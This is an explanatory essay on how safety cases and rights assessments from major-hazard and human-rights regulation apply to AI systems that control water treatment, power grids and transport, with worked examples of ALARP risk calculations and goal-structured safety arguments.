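# Safety Cases and Rights Assessments for AI Controlling Critical Infrastructure

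## What changes when an AI system takes a control function?

Critical infrastructure is the equipment that a society cannot do without for long, such as electricity grids, water supply, railways, roads and air traffic control. Before an operator lets an AI system run part of it, someone has to judge whether that is acceptable. Two older traditions offer ways to do this. Regulators of hazardous industries ask for a safety case, which is an evidence-backed argument that the risk is low enough. Human rights and data protection lawyers ask for a rights assessment, which sets out whom the system could affect, which of their rights it could affect, and what remedy they would have. The two traditions developed separately, and the people who shaped them were mostly not thinking about software that learns its behaviour from data.

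A control function is a task whose output changes the state of physical infrastructure, such as opening a circuit breaker, setting a chemical dose, or giving a train authority to move. Answering customers' emails and checking drone photographs for trees too close to a power line are not control functions, though a utility may use AI for both and report them under the same heading.

Automatic control is old. Protective relays measure the current in a power line and can disconnect it in a fraction of a second without a human decision, and driverless metro trains have carried passengers since the 1980s. Engineers wrote the rules for these systems. A relay, for example, opens a breaker if the current stays above a set value for a set time. An outsider can read that rule, test it on either side of the threshold, and dispute the threshold with the engineer. With a learned controller, engineers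 choose the training data, the type of model and the quantity that training should minimise, but training determines how sensor readings lead to actions. The resulting model may have thousands of branches or millions of parameters, with no single line that states a rule like the relay's.

### Five levels of control

People say that AI "runs" a plant to describe very different arrangements. A useful way to sort them is by who or what takes the last step before the equipment moves. The examples below illustrate the levels and do not describe systems in service.

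| Level | Grid | Water | Transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicts tomorrow evening's demand | Predicts algae in a reservoir | Predicts which trains will run late |
| Advising | Recommends which generators to start | Recommends a pump schedule | Recommends which train to hold at a junction |
| Acting after approval | Opens a breaker once an operator confirms | Changes a chlorine dose once an operator confirms | Sets a route once a signaller confirms |
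| Acting alone | Adjusts voltage settings through the day | Resets a chemical dose every few minutes | Retimes traffic signals across a city |
| Protective shutdown | Trips a line when the current looks dangerous | Stops a dosing pump when a reading is out of range | Applies a train's emergency brake |

A bad forecast can hurt people, but only through somebody's decision. If the software predicts a mild evening and it turns out cold, the grid operator has too little generation ready, but still has some hours to check other forecasts and arrange more by phone. Software that gives advice also weighs the options, so the operator sees its conclusion but may not see the alternatives.

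Human approval is often a weaker safeguard than it appears. It works when the person has time to check, has information that did not come from the same software, and can easily refuse. If an operator confirms three hundred suggestions in a shift and rejects none, their approval is not a useful check. A system's actual level of autonomy therefore depends on how people use it, and may differ from the level given in the design documents.

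When the software acts alone, its errors affect the plant before anyone notices them. How much this matters depends on how fast the harm develops and whether the plant has independent protection, meaning a separate device or check that keeps the plant safe when the controller is wrong and shares no cause of failure with it. One example is a mechanical stop that caps a dosing pump's output whatever the software commands. A second program that reads the same meter as the controller would not be independent, even if a different company wrote it, because a faulty meter would give both programs the wrong reading.

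The protective shutdown belongs at the top because it is usually that last protection. If an AI system gets the shutdown wrong, the operator has no further protection unless someone has built another layer. The system can leave a damaged line live or cut off a healthy one, and several needless trips together can black out a region. Emergency shutdowns are also harder to evaluate than routine control because they happen so rarely. A controller that resets a dose every five minutes gives engineers about 105,000 settings a year to study, but a plant may need a particular emergency shutdown once in ten years, or never. A long record without an emergency is therefore very little evidence that the shutdown would work.

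### Water plants where software sets the dose

The clearest current case of a learned controller acting alone is at a water treatment plant in Hwaseong, South Korea, run by the state water company K-water. The system is in daily use, and the plant has a capacity of 260,000 cubic metres a day. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), a company presentation, describes AI control of all eight treatment processes, from the opening of the inlet valves to the rate of ozone injection. The American Water Works Association (AWWA, 2025), whose leaders toured the plant in November 2025, reported that AI runs the major processes, including chemical dosing and filtration. A Tokyo Metropolitan Government document describes human involvement in the chemical injection rates as "minimal". These sources agree, although none is an audit.

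One example of the change is the dosing of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine particles in water clump together and settle out. Previously, an operator tested the water in the laboratory, compared the result with a reference table of past data, set the dose by hand and then tested the water again. According to Shin, responding to a sudden change in water quality took more than 30 minutes. In the new method, sensors measure temperature, acidity, turbidity (cloudiness) and electrical conductivity, and a clustering algorithm sorts the incoming water into one of ten types. Each type has its own regression model, with separate models for conditions such as heavy rain, high turbidity and excessive algae. The model predicts the right injection rate, and the system doses at that rate and corrects itself using the measured result.

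The models are random forests, boosted decision trees and nearest-neighbour methods, all ordinary by the standards of 2026. They learn from one to three years of plant data and recalculate every one to five minutes. Shin says the system easily handles sudden changes in water quality, which is believable for changes that resemble something in those years. A flood of the kind that comes every twenty years may well not be in the data. A plain clustering method will also assign that floodwater to the nearest of the ten types, unless engineers have added a check for water that resembles none of them.

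This pace also makes it hard to keep requiring human approval before the AI acts in a plant like this. If all eight processes updated at the slower rate of once every five minutes, staff would have to approve 96 new settings an hour. According to the Tokyo document, the plant has 25 employees, who work two shifts in teams of four. Some processes surely change less often, such as the schedule for scraping sludge out of the basins, but a team of four could not properly review even a third of those settings and do any other work. The operator would have to either slow the controller down or approve settings without properly reviewing them.

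Shin claims "zero human error" for the system and puts the yearly savings at $6.79 million, including $1.94 million from chemicals and disinfection and $3.15 million from reduced inspection. If no operator sets the dose, an operator's slip can no longer cause a wrong one, but a bad sensor, a gap in the training data or a mistake in the code can, and people are responsible for all of those. The presentation doesn't describe an override, independent protection or anything else that would stop a wrong dose. K-water may well have both safeguards. A safety case would describe them on its first page, but a presentation to other utilities about costs and awards doesn't have to. Shin does mention that the filter schedule takes the time-of-day electricity tariff as an input, so cost now affects the control of a treatment step, and somebody would need to show that it never takes priority over water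 quality.

It is less clear how far this extends beyond Hwaseong. Shin gives a figure of 43 plants nationwide but does not say how many run all eight processes without human intervention. Daejeon, another Korean city, offers a narrower but clearer case. Its waterworks announced a system that determines and controls the coagulant dose at its Wolpyeong plant, in full operation from May 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. The city expected to use about 5% less coagulant. It also uses AI to predict algae, manganese and odour-causing substances in the watershed that supplies it, so one utility can use AI at two levels at once, forecasting and control.

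Other projects are at earlier stages. The Korea Institute of Civil Engineering and Building Technology has developed and demonstrated its own autonomous treatment control, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. The City of Busan plans autonomous operation, with construction due to start in the second half of 2026 and finish in 2029. In the United States, a Water Research Foundation project will test machine-learning control of chloramination (disinfection with compounds of chlorine and ammonia) at full scale in wastewater treatment, according to Water Online's *Carollo Engineers To Lead Full-Scale Application Of Machine Learning*. Bluefield Research's *K-water Builds Global Momentum with AI-Powered Solutions* (2025) reports that K-water agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to develop large language models for the water sector and frameworks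 for autonomous plant operation. If that leads to a language model choosing plant settings, the safety argument would have to be very different from one for a regression model with four inputs and one output.

The main source on AI that acts after human approval is a vendor's description. In Water Online's *Human-AI Integration Is Redefining Digital Water Management Operations*, the water-software supplier Xylem Vue describes AI agents that coordinate work across a utility's systems, while the operator defines which critical decisions need human validation. Human control then depends a good deal on what counts as "critical" and on who draws up the list.

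Until recently, most of this was research. *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning for Optimizing Pump Sustainability in Real-World Water Distribution Networks* (2023) used four years of a utility's records, at 15-minute intervals, to build a simulation of a network with six pump and valve stations, six reservoirs and 18 demand zones. In the simulation, the researchers trained a program by trial and error to recommend pump and valve settings for the next 24 hours, not to control a real network. *GVFs in the Real World* (2023) worked with a real drinking-water plant but covered only prediction. The difficulties it describes still apply to anyone who wants to go beyond prediction: the plant's data are noisy and often incomplete, sensors reveal only part of the plant's state, and the plant switches between modes, such as producing water and washing its own filters.

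### Grids, where AI mostly forecasts and advises

Grid operators say they have been more cautious. PJM coordinates the transmission grid in all or part of 13 US states. In October 2026, its chief strategy officer, Khan (2026), listed many possible uses for AI in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, including outage planning, forecasting and checking how well power plants follow instructions. The one Khan described as already in service is HyperQ, a tool from Google's Tapestry project that reviews applications to connect new power plants and flags deficiencies in the paperwork. HyperQ advises staff and does not operate grid equipment. Khan also said, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid."

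Much of the other news from 2026 is of this type. *Machine Learning Curves* (Walton, 2026) covers work by the Texas grid operator ERCOT and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on machine learning for connection planning. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is funding tools to support grid operators in real time. That use is closer to the control room, but the tools have not yet been deployed.

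Hydro-Québec, the Canadian utility, is introducing AI at the forecasting level by running the AI model beside its older one, and staff look into large disparities between the two. Verdict quotes a source named Clermont as saying, "When they get confident, Hydro-Québec will stop using the old model." This procedure is sensible because the actual outcome later shows which forecast was closer. Controllers are harder to compare this way, since the plant receives only one dose or one switching command and nobody sees what the other controller's choice would have done. A numerical definition of "confident" would also help, because switching off the old model ends the comparison.

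One plausible reason for the difference between grids and water is time. Water spends hours in basins before it reaches a tap, so a wrong dose leaves a window in which someone can notice. Trouble on a transmission network can spread in seconds and across several states. OATI, a vendor of grid software, repeats an industry comparison: 99% accuracy is a triumph in targeted marketing and a catastrophic failure rate in power system operations. The arithmetic bears this out. A controller that acts every five minutes acts 288 times a day, and if 1% of those actions are wrong, the operator has about three wrong actions every day. Whether three is catastrophic depends on what each one does and what stands behind the controller, which an accuracy figure leaves out. (OATI goes on to argue that utilities should move from pilots to deployment, as one would expect of a vendor.)

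The line between advice and control may be less clear at the edges of the grid. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* lists demand response, which means getting customers to use less electricity during shortages, and the aggregation of distributed resources among utilities' current uses of deep learning. Software that only estimates how much customers will save is forecasting, but if it sends the signal that turns down fifty thousand thermostats, it acts on its own, and the combined reduction can be as large as a power station's output.

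Regulators are still learning how utilities use AI. On 17 September 2026, the New York Public Service Commission, which oversees the state's utilities, ordered electric, gas and water companies to file a complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days, along with their AI policies and procedures. The order, which Walton (2026) calls an audit in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, is better understood as the start of one, because the commission said it would judge the procedures against commonly accepted frameworks for AI governance after receiving the filings. According to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026), utilities must report twice a year and state whether they use classical machine learning or generative AI. The article describes the requirement as one of the first of its kind in the country. Connecticut's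 attorney general and consumer counsel have petitioned their state's regulator for a review, according to Greenwich Free Press' *AG Tong and Consumer Counsel Coleman Petition PURA for Probe of AI*.

In the examples that came up in New York, utilities use AI to predict outages and electricity use, inspect equipment, answer customers and analyse drone images of vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for large new customers. None of these systems switches a line. But the commission's definition of an AI system covers software that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments", which includes nearly everything from forecasting to acting alone. The commission could not tell which systems can move a valve from an inventory sorted by model type alone. A small regression model that sets a chlorine dose deserves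 more of its attention than a large language model that drafts letters.

A utility that uses AI only for forecasting can manage for a while without records of what the system did and why. Once the software acts alone, a missing log means that investigators cannot say after an accident whether the software caused it. Wilden (2026) reported in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* in October 2026 that uneven outputs, and outputs that nobody can audit, were holding back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement and not a survey, so it is weak evidence of how many utilities have the problem. A utility could start logging inputs and outputs next month, but explaining why a learned controller acted as it did is much harder.

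### Air traffic and the question of cause

Aviation provided an example of that uncertainty in November 2026. The US Federal Aviation Administration announced that it would expand SMART, an air traffic planning system, nationwide. Days later, on 13 November, it ordered a nationwide ground stop, which keeps aircraft from departing. People suspected that AI was the cause. However, Smith (2026) reports in *AI Is the Punching Bag. Accountability Is the Point* that the agency's preliminary explanation was that excessive network traffic had destabilised telecommunications equipment, in circumstances that included work on a router.

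A planning system forecasts or advises, since human controllers still clear each aircraft to move. The ground stop is air traffic control's equivalent of a protective shutdown. So even a system that did not directly control aircraft was blamed for a shutdown within days, and answering that suspicion required an account of the network fault. An agency that could not reconstruct what its software had done would have had no evidence to support a denial.

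In transport, the systems that set traffic lights or signal to a train that the track ahead is clear are closer examples of a control function than driverless taxis, which are vehicles that use the road.

### Two kinds of harm

Most discussion of AI in infrastructure concerns failure harm, which occurs when a system does not work as its designers intended and somebody gets hurt. For example, a controller might add too little chlorine to drinking water, making people ill, or send two trains onto the same stretch of track.

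An AI system can also cause harm while working as designed, if it shares out outages, delay or surveillance unfairly. We call this distribution harm. Suppose a grid runs short of power on ten winter evenings, and each time a controller has to cut off one of two equal-sized districts for two hours. Its designers told it to minimise the economic cost of lost supply. One district is full of offices and the other is a housing estate, where an hour without power costs less, so the controller cuts off the estate every time. By spring the estate has had 20 hours without power and the offices none, whereas rotation would have given each district ten.

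Whether that outcome is unfair is debatable. A defender would say that the controller kept the total cost to society as low as possible, and that the utility could compensate the estate out of the savings. A critic would answer that utilities seldom do, that the residents never agreed to it, and that an hour without power looks "cheap" there partly because the residents are poor. A similar problem arises on railways. A program that minimises total passenger delay will hold a branch-line train carrying 40 people for an express carrying 600. Each decision will be right, but over a year the branch-line passengers will do most of the waiting.

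AI control systems tend to bring surveillance with them. K-water's system includes cameras whose software detects fires, leaks and people who have fallen, as well as intruders, loitering, and workers without helmets or insulating gloves. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, presents the video system as a matter of site safety and security, and it would help a worker who collapses alone at night. The same cameras also continuously watch everyone else on site. Better accuracy reduces the harm caused by system failures, but it also makes the cameras more effective as surveillance.

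New York's regulators listed both kinds of harm together. They worried about hallucinations, misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", which are ways a system can fail, and about algorithmic bias and data privacy, which can do damage even when the system is functioning. But when they summed up the danger, as quoted by Utility Dive, they mentioned only the "safety and reliability" of infrastructure and left out the people harmed by bias. This is an easy mistake for utility regulators, who have long measured reliability but have much less experience measuring who is harmed when service is unreliable.

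The distinction is sometimes unclear. If someone on the housing estate depends on an electric breathing machine, a correctly functioning controller can kill them by cutting off the power. It would be reasonable for an engineer to attribute that death to a hazard nobody had identified, and for a lawyer to call it a violation of the right to life.

### Hazard, risk and the ways to regulate them

A hazard is anything with the potential to cause harm, such as a tank of chlorine, a live conductor, or two trains on converging tracks. A controller helps contain hazards and is seldom one itself, but its failure can allow them to cause harm.

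Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. A one-in-a-thousand chance each year of killing ten people and a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing one both average 0.01 deaths a year. But many people, and some regulators, consider the first worse, so every risk figure depends on a choice about how to count harm.

Prescriptive regulation specifies the measures operators must take, such as which type of relay to fit, how often to test the water, and how many qualified staff to keep in the control room. Inspectors can check compliance quickly, and everyone knows what is required. But if a staffing rule was written when staff did the controlling, an operator may still fully comply with it after software has taken over.

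Goal-based regulation sets the required outcome in law and leaves the means to the duty holder, the organisation legally responsible for the risk, which is usually the operator. This works better for new technology because nobody has to foresee the technology when writing the law. But the operator must be able to argue that its approach achieves the outcome, and the regulator must be able to judge that argument, so both need people who understand the system.

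A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. For a dosing controller, the top claim might be that no dose it sets can make the water unsafe. The argument would be that the controller stays within limits and that a separate cap holds if it does not, and the evidence would be test records for both. A regulator or independent assessor then looks for flaws in the case. Because a safety case applies only to the stated environment, a case built on one river's water does not transfer to another river.

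A rights assessment is a written examination, done before a system is used, of how it may affect people's legal rights and how the operator will prevent and remedy harm. It starts with the people affected, such as residents of an estate, a worker on camera or a passenger on a branch line, rather than the equipment. The EU's AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to carry one out, though not for critical infrastructure.

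### What each step up takes away

Each move up the scale removes something that used to catch errors. When a forecast becomes advice, the operator no longer weighs the options independently. When advice becomes a command that waits for approval, the operator no longer works out the action step by step, which is often when people notice that something is wrong. When the software acts alone, there is no pause before the equipment moves, and when it also takes over the protective shutdown, there is no longer a separate device that works independently of it. Automation can also remove a check on distribution harm, because a dispatcher who keeps cutting off the same estate will eventually hear from its residents and may feel bad enough to rotate the cuts. K-water has moved most of the way up this scale for coagulant and chlorine, while PJM says it will not do so for the grid. What should an operator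 have to show, and to whom, before taking each step?

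## How does a safety case work in major-hazard regulation?

For decades, regulators of nuclear sites, oil platforms and chemical plants have required each operator to show in writing that it has looked for every way its plant could cause a major accident, and that it has cut the risk as far as is reasonable. Under the strictest rules, the operator cannot start the plant until the regulator has accepted the argument.

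### From nuclear sites to Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which compares traditional safety cases with newer ones for AI models. Chemical plants followed after two accidents. In 1974, a badly designed modification to a plant at Flixborough, England, failed, and escaping cyclohexane exploded, killing 28 people. Two years later, a chemical plant at Seveso, Italy, released a highly toxic cloud over the surrounding area. From 1984, British manufacturers that used certain dangerous substances had to show the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, that they had identified their major hazards and had adequate controls.

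Offshore oil operators had no such duty. They followed detailed regulations made under a 1971 Act, which covered operational safety, health and welfare, emergency procedures, and construction and survey (Barrell, 1992). On 6 July 1988 an explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform run by Occidental, started fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Most likely, the night shift had restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve. The permit-to-work system, the paperwork shifts use to inform each other of equipment taken out of service, should have prevented the restart. The same system had already failed in a fatal accident in 1987, for which a court fined Occidental.

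Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, reported in November 1990. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, told Parliament that government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies (Hansard, 1990). Cullen complained that the inspection system did too little to examine how Occidental managed safety. An inspector with a list of required equipment could have confirmed that Piper Alpha had automatic fire pumps, but on the night of the fire they were on manual control.

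Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should carry out a full safety assessment of each installation and submit it to the regulator as a safety case. No new installation should start work until the regulator had accepted its safety case. New regulations would mostly set goals, though Cullen expected some detailed rules would still be needed. According to The Independent's *Five years later they are still in peril on the sea*, Cullen said the energy department's attachment to narrow prescriptive rules had held back offshore safety by "many years".

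Prescriptive rules may not have been the only problem. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, told Parliament that the department had eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's description of their work as superficial to the point of being of little use. Wakeham maintained that Cullen had not questioned the inspections in their own terms. If Dobson was right, goal-based rules alone could not have fixed the system, because regulators need more expertise to apply them. A utility regulator with only a handful of staff to assess a learned controller would be in a similar position.

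According to HSE, the first offshore safety case regulations took effect on 31 May 1993. Operators finished implementing them in November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*). Regulations made in 2005 replaced them in April 2006. Most British installations now come under *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which Britain made to implement an EU directive and has since extended to carbon storage and offshore hydrogen.

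### Building a case for a chlorine store

A hypothetical waterworks keeps drums of chlorine beside a row of houses, enough for the onshore major-hazard rules to apply. Its operator wants to show that the store is acceptably safe.

The operator starts by describing the system: how much chlorine there is, where it is stored, what pipes and hoses connect to it, who works there and who lives nearby. The description also has to cover neighbouring sites that could start an accident or suffer from one. If it leaves out a nursery that opened last year, the later steps will not count the children and staff there among the people an accident could kill.

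Next the operator looks for hazards. A common method is the hazard and operability study, in which engineers and operating staff go through the plant pipe by pipe and ask what would happen if there were no flow, too much flow or flow in the wrong direction. The offshore rules require operators to identify *all* hazards that could cause a major accident. Nobody can prove that a list is complete, so in practice the operator shows that the right people searched systematically and had studied past accidents.

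To estimate the risk, the operator works out how often each accident might happen and how many people it would hurt. Suppose a hose fails badly once in 500 years, the wind blows towards the houses one time in five, and staff fail to close the valve quickly enough one time in four. Multiplying these gives a deadly release once in 10,000 years. Adding an automatic valve that closes when a detector senses gas, and that fails one time in ten, would reduce this to once in 100,000 years.

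The multiplication works only if the failures are independent. Suppose the same gas detector both warns the staff and closes the valve, and is out of order 5% of the time. Both safeguards then fail whenever the detector does, and that alone produces a deadly release once in 50,000 years, twice the total frequency the operator claimed.

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), sets an order of preference for safeguards in *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*. The operator should first try to eliminate the hazard, then to reduce it, and only then to control it, preferably with engineered protection rather than procedures. At the waterworks, the operator would first consider using a less dangerous disinfectant, then storing fewer drums, then fitting the automatic valve, and finally relying on staff instructions. Having a person approve an AI system's commands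 is a procedural safeguard, so it would rank below a mechanical limit on the dose.

ONR also expects operators to consider the new risks that a safeguard brings, such as a safety device activating for no reason. If the automatic valve closes on a false alarm, the town's water is not disinfected until someone notices.

### How low is low enough?

The operator must then show that the estimated risk is acceptable. British regulators divide risk into three bands, using limits from HSE's 2001 report *Reducing risks, protecting people*. For a worker, a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year is normally intolerable. For a member of the public who has the risk imposed on them, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. Below about 1 in a million a year, the risk is "broadly acceptable" for both groups. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

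HSE has archived the 2001 document and is reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors, but says it does not intend to change the principles behind these bands. Companies use the limits widely, but Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that they often use them badly. One easy mistake is to compare each hazard separately with a limit meant for a person's total risk. A worker who faces twenty hazards, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, has a total risk of about 1 in 500, twice the limit.

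The limits above apply to each person's individual risk, which suits a factory better than a city's water supply. Suppose a dosing fault would kill 50 of a city's 500,000 residents and has a 1 in 2,000 chance of happening each year. Each resident's annual risk is then 1 in 20 million, far inside the acceptable band. The fault would still fail a separate criterion in HSE's 2001 document, under which the chance of a single accident killing 50 or more people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. But HSE treated this "societal" risk less strictly than individual risk. In *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which it has since withdrawn, HSE told its inspectors not to enforce reductions in risks that were a concern only on societal grounds.

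The ALARP test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a claim over a miner who died when an unsupported underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith held that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between them, with the sacrifice far outweighing the risk. An operator must therefore adopt a measure that costs slightly more than it is worth, even though it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

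The trade magazine SHP points out, in *Legislation and proportionality*, that *Edwards* was a personal-injury claim, not a criminal case, and that it predates the 1974 Act under which HSE prosecutes employers. ONR replies in effect that later rulings have followed *Edwards*. But the courts have never said how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, so the figures regulators use are policy rather than law.

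Most ALARP decisions involve no calculation. Inspectors usually compare the operator's controls with recognised good practice, as HSE explains in *ALARP "at a glance"*. An operator who wants to do something else has to show that it works at least as well. For a new technology there may be no good practice to follow, and the operator then has to argue from first principles. ONR reduces this argument to what more the operator could do and why it shouldn't do it. Whether the operator can afford the measure doesn't count. An operator that introduces a learned controller will often have to make this longer argument, because few others have used one.

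### What the automatic valve is worth

The operator of the chlorine store can now ask how much it would have to spend on the automatic valve. Assume that a release would kill ten people and that the valve would last 25 years. It cuts the yearly chance of a release from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, a reduction of 0.00009. The expected number of lives saved is therefore

0.00009 × 10 people × 25 years = 0.0225.

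At a round £2 million per life, this is worth £45,000. If the operator has to spend up to ten times the benefit, the limit is £450,000. *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, which HSE updated in November 2026, gives the current official cost to society of a fatal injury at work as £2,264,000 in 2025 prices. About three quarters of that is for the loss of life itself, and the rest is financial. At this value, the valve's benefit is £50,940.

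The operator has to spend more than £50,940, and how much more depends on who would die. HSE's rules of thumb for this go back to the 1987 inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station.

| Who is at risk | Disproportion factor | Most the operator would have to spend |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low risk | 2 | £101,880 |
| Workers | Up to 3 | £152,820 |
| Public, high risk | 10 | £509,400 |

If the valve costs £200,000, the operator would have to fit it to protect ten neighbours at high risk, but not to protect ten of its own workers. These neighbours are at high risk because, if the same ten people are always in the houses, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying every year, which is the limit for the public. If the risk were just above that limit, the regulator would expect the operator to reduce it almost regardless of cost.

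These figures give later benefits the same weight as immediate ones. Discounting later benefits at the 1.5% yearly rate in HSE's 2023 guidance lowers the benefit to about £42,200 and the highest ceiling to about £422,000. The figures also count only deaths, and would be higher if they included the injuries and evacuation that a chlorine release would cause.

The estimate of how often the hose fails matters more than either. If it fails once in 50 years rather than once in 500, the valve is worth £509,400 before anyone applies a disproportion factor. HSE therefore expects operators to vary their assumptions and see whether the answer changes, especially when they use the calculation to argue against a safety measure. Hoses have decades of failure records, but a new learned controller may have none, and an analyst who has to guess the failure rate can get almost any answer.

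One of HSE's examples has the same difficulty. HSE calls spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people "obviously proportionate", but doesn't say how likely the explosion is. Over 25 years, with HSE's value of a life and a factor of ten, the lives saved justify that sum only if the chance of an explosion is at least about 1 in 85,000 each year. Most people would probably agree with HSE anyway, which suggests that they care about more than the expected number of deaths.

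HSE does not allow a cost-benefit calculation to be the only argument in an ALARP decision, or to undermine good practice. If other chlorine stores of this kind normally have automatic valves, the waterworks should expect to fit one whatever the result of its cost-benefit calculation.

### Drawing the argument as a tree

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a reader can easily lose track of which test report supports which claim. Goal Structuring Notation, which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, shows the argument as a tree. Claims, called goals, go in rectangles. A parallelogram holds a strategy, which explains how the goals below it add up to the one above. Circles hold the evidence, which the notation calls solutions, and rounded boxes hold the context in which a claim is meant to be true. A small tree for the chlorine store might look like this:

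- **Goal 1:** The chlorine store is acceptably safe for staff and neighbours.
  - **Context:** This site, its present stock of drums and the houses that stand there now.
  - **Strategy:** Show that the search for hazards was thorough, then deal with each hazard in turn.
    - **Goal 2:** The operator has identified the major hazards.
      - **Evidence:** Records of the hazard study and a review of accidents at similar sites.
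    - **Goal 3:** The risk from a hose failure is ALARP.
      - **Goal 3.1:** A hose failure causes a deadly release less than once in 100,000 years.
        - **Evidence:** Hose failure records, wind data, emergency drills and valve tests.
      - **Goal 3.2:** No single fault can disable both the staff's warning and the automatic valve.
        - **Evidence:** An analysis of the detectors, wiring and power supplies.
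      - **Goal 3.3:** Any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.
        - **Evidence:** A costed list of the measures that the operator rejected.
    - **Goal 4:** The risk from a dropped drum is ALARP. (Not yet developed.)

The last goal would carry a small diamond, which marks a claim that still needs support. The operator cannot honestly claim Goal 1 until it supplies that support.

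A reviewer spends most of the time on the links between evidence and claims. For example, the valve tests under Goal 3.1 may show that the valve closed every month for two years, but if staff always ran the test on a mild afternoon, the results don't show whether the valve would close in a hard frost. The operator has to explain why the test conditions were representative, or test again in freezing weather. Feakins and colleagues criticise some safety cases for advanced AI models for leaving out this kind of explanation. In one, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new type of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

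A well-drawn tree can still be wrong. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for cases that only justify decisions the company has already made. The best protection is to start the case while the design can still change. If the analysis for Goal 3.2 finds a shared detector at that stage, the operator can simply order a second one.

### Acceptance, examination and revision

Under the 2015 offshore regulations, the operator of a production platform must submit its safety case at least six months before operations begin, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. The regulator sees the design even earlier, when the operator can still act on its comments. If the regulator thinks the measures against a major accident are insufficient, it can prohibit the operation.

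Onshore, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) require operators of the sites with the largest quantities of dangerous substances to show in a safety report that they have taken "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE interprets this as the ALARP test. The regulator examines the report and sends the operator its conclusions but, unlike offshore, does not formally accept the report. It must stop a site whose measures are seriously deficient. A chemical works that is already running can therefore keep operating while the regulator reads a revised report, whereas an offshore operator must wait for acceptance before making a material change to its case.

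The two systems differ less than this suggests, since an onshore operator that ignored the regulator's conclusions would soon face enforcement. But if the regulator is short of staff, a new offshore platform cannot start operating, while an existing chemical site keeps operating before the regulator has finished checking its report.

Operators have to review both kinds of document thoroughly at least every five years. Offshore, they also have to revise the case whenever they make a material change to the installation, and normally send the revision to the regulator three months in advance. The regulator can also order a revision, and if it rejects what the operator sends back, it can suspend the case, which shuts the installation down.

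The offshore regulations define safety-critical elements as parts of an installation, expressly including computer programs, whose failure could cause or contribute substantially to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent one. A learned controller that could open a valve on a gas line would almost certainly meet this definition. An independent verifier helps check whether safety-critical elements are suitable, and cannot be someone who has been responsible for what they are checking.

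The three-month wait would be awkward for such a controller. If an operator retrains it every month, and each retraining counts as a material change, the second and third versions would be ready before the regulator had to decide on the first. The operator could freeze the model between reviews, or ask the regulator to accept a case covering a range of models, with fixed limits on what any of them can do. The safety argument would then depend mainly on those limits.

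### What grids and waterworks use instead

Most power grids and waterworks do not have to submit a safety case for their everyday operation. For example, a waterworks may need a safety report for its chlorine store but no similar document for the software that controls how much chlorine goes into the water.

Grid operators rely on the N-1 rule, which requires a grid with N elements, such as lines, transformers and generators, to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Suppose two lines supply a city, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts and each carrying 600. If one fails, the other has to take all 1,200 and will overload. The operator therefore has to keep the total at 1,000 megawatts or less, or have a response ready that works before the second line fails too. Every few minutes, control-room software simulates the loss of each important element in turn and checks that the remaining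 currents and voltages would stay within limits. After a real loss, the operators have to restore the grid to a state in which it could survive another.

The rule is easy to check and does not depend on anyone's estimate of how often lines fail, so it treats a line that fails every winter the same as one that has never failed. It also protects poorly against simultaneous failures. In August 2019, after a lightning strike, Britain lost a wind farm and output from a gas-fired power station almost at the same time, and automatic protection cut off about a million customers to save the rest of the grid. Many grid codes require operators to plan for some double losses, such as two circuits on the same pylons, but they choose these based on which equipment could fail together. A faulty controller with authority over forty breakers could open any combination of them, and a study that removes one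 line at a time would not have tested the effects.

Drinking water has something closer to a safety case, the water safety plan, which the World Health Organization has recommended since the 2004 edition of its drinking-water guidelines. A team from the utility maps the supply from the catchment to the tap, lists what could go wrong at each stage, and checks that each hazard has a working control. The team then sets limits for monitoring and writes down what staff must do when a reading crosses one. For example, the plan might require chlorine in water leaving the plant to stay between 0.5 and 1.5 milligrams a litre, and require staff to use a standby pump and call the duty manager if it drops lower.

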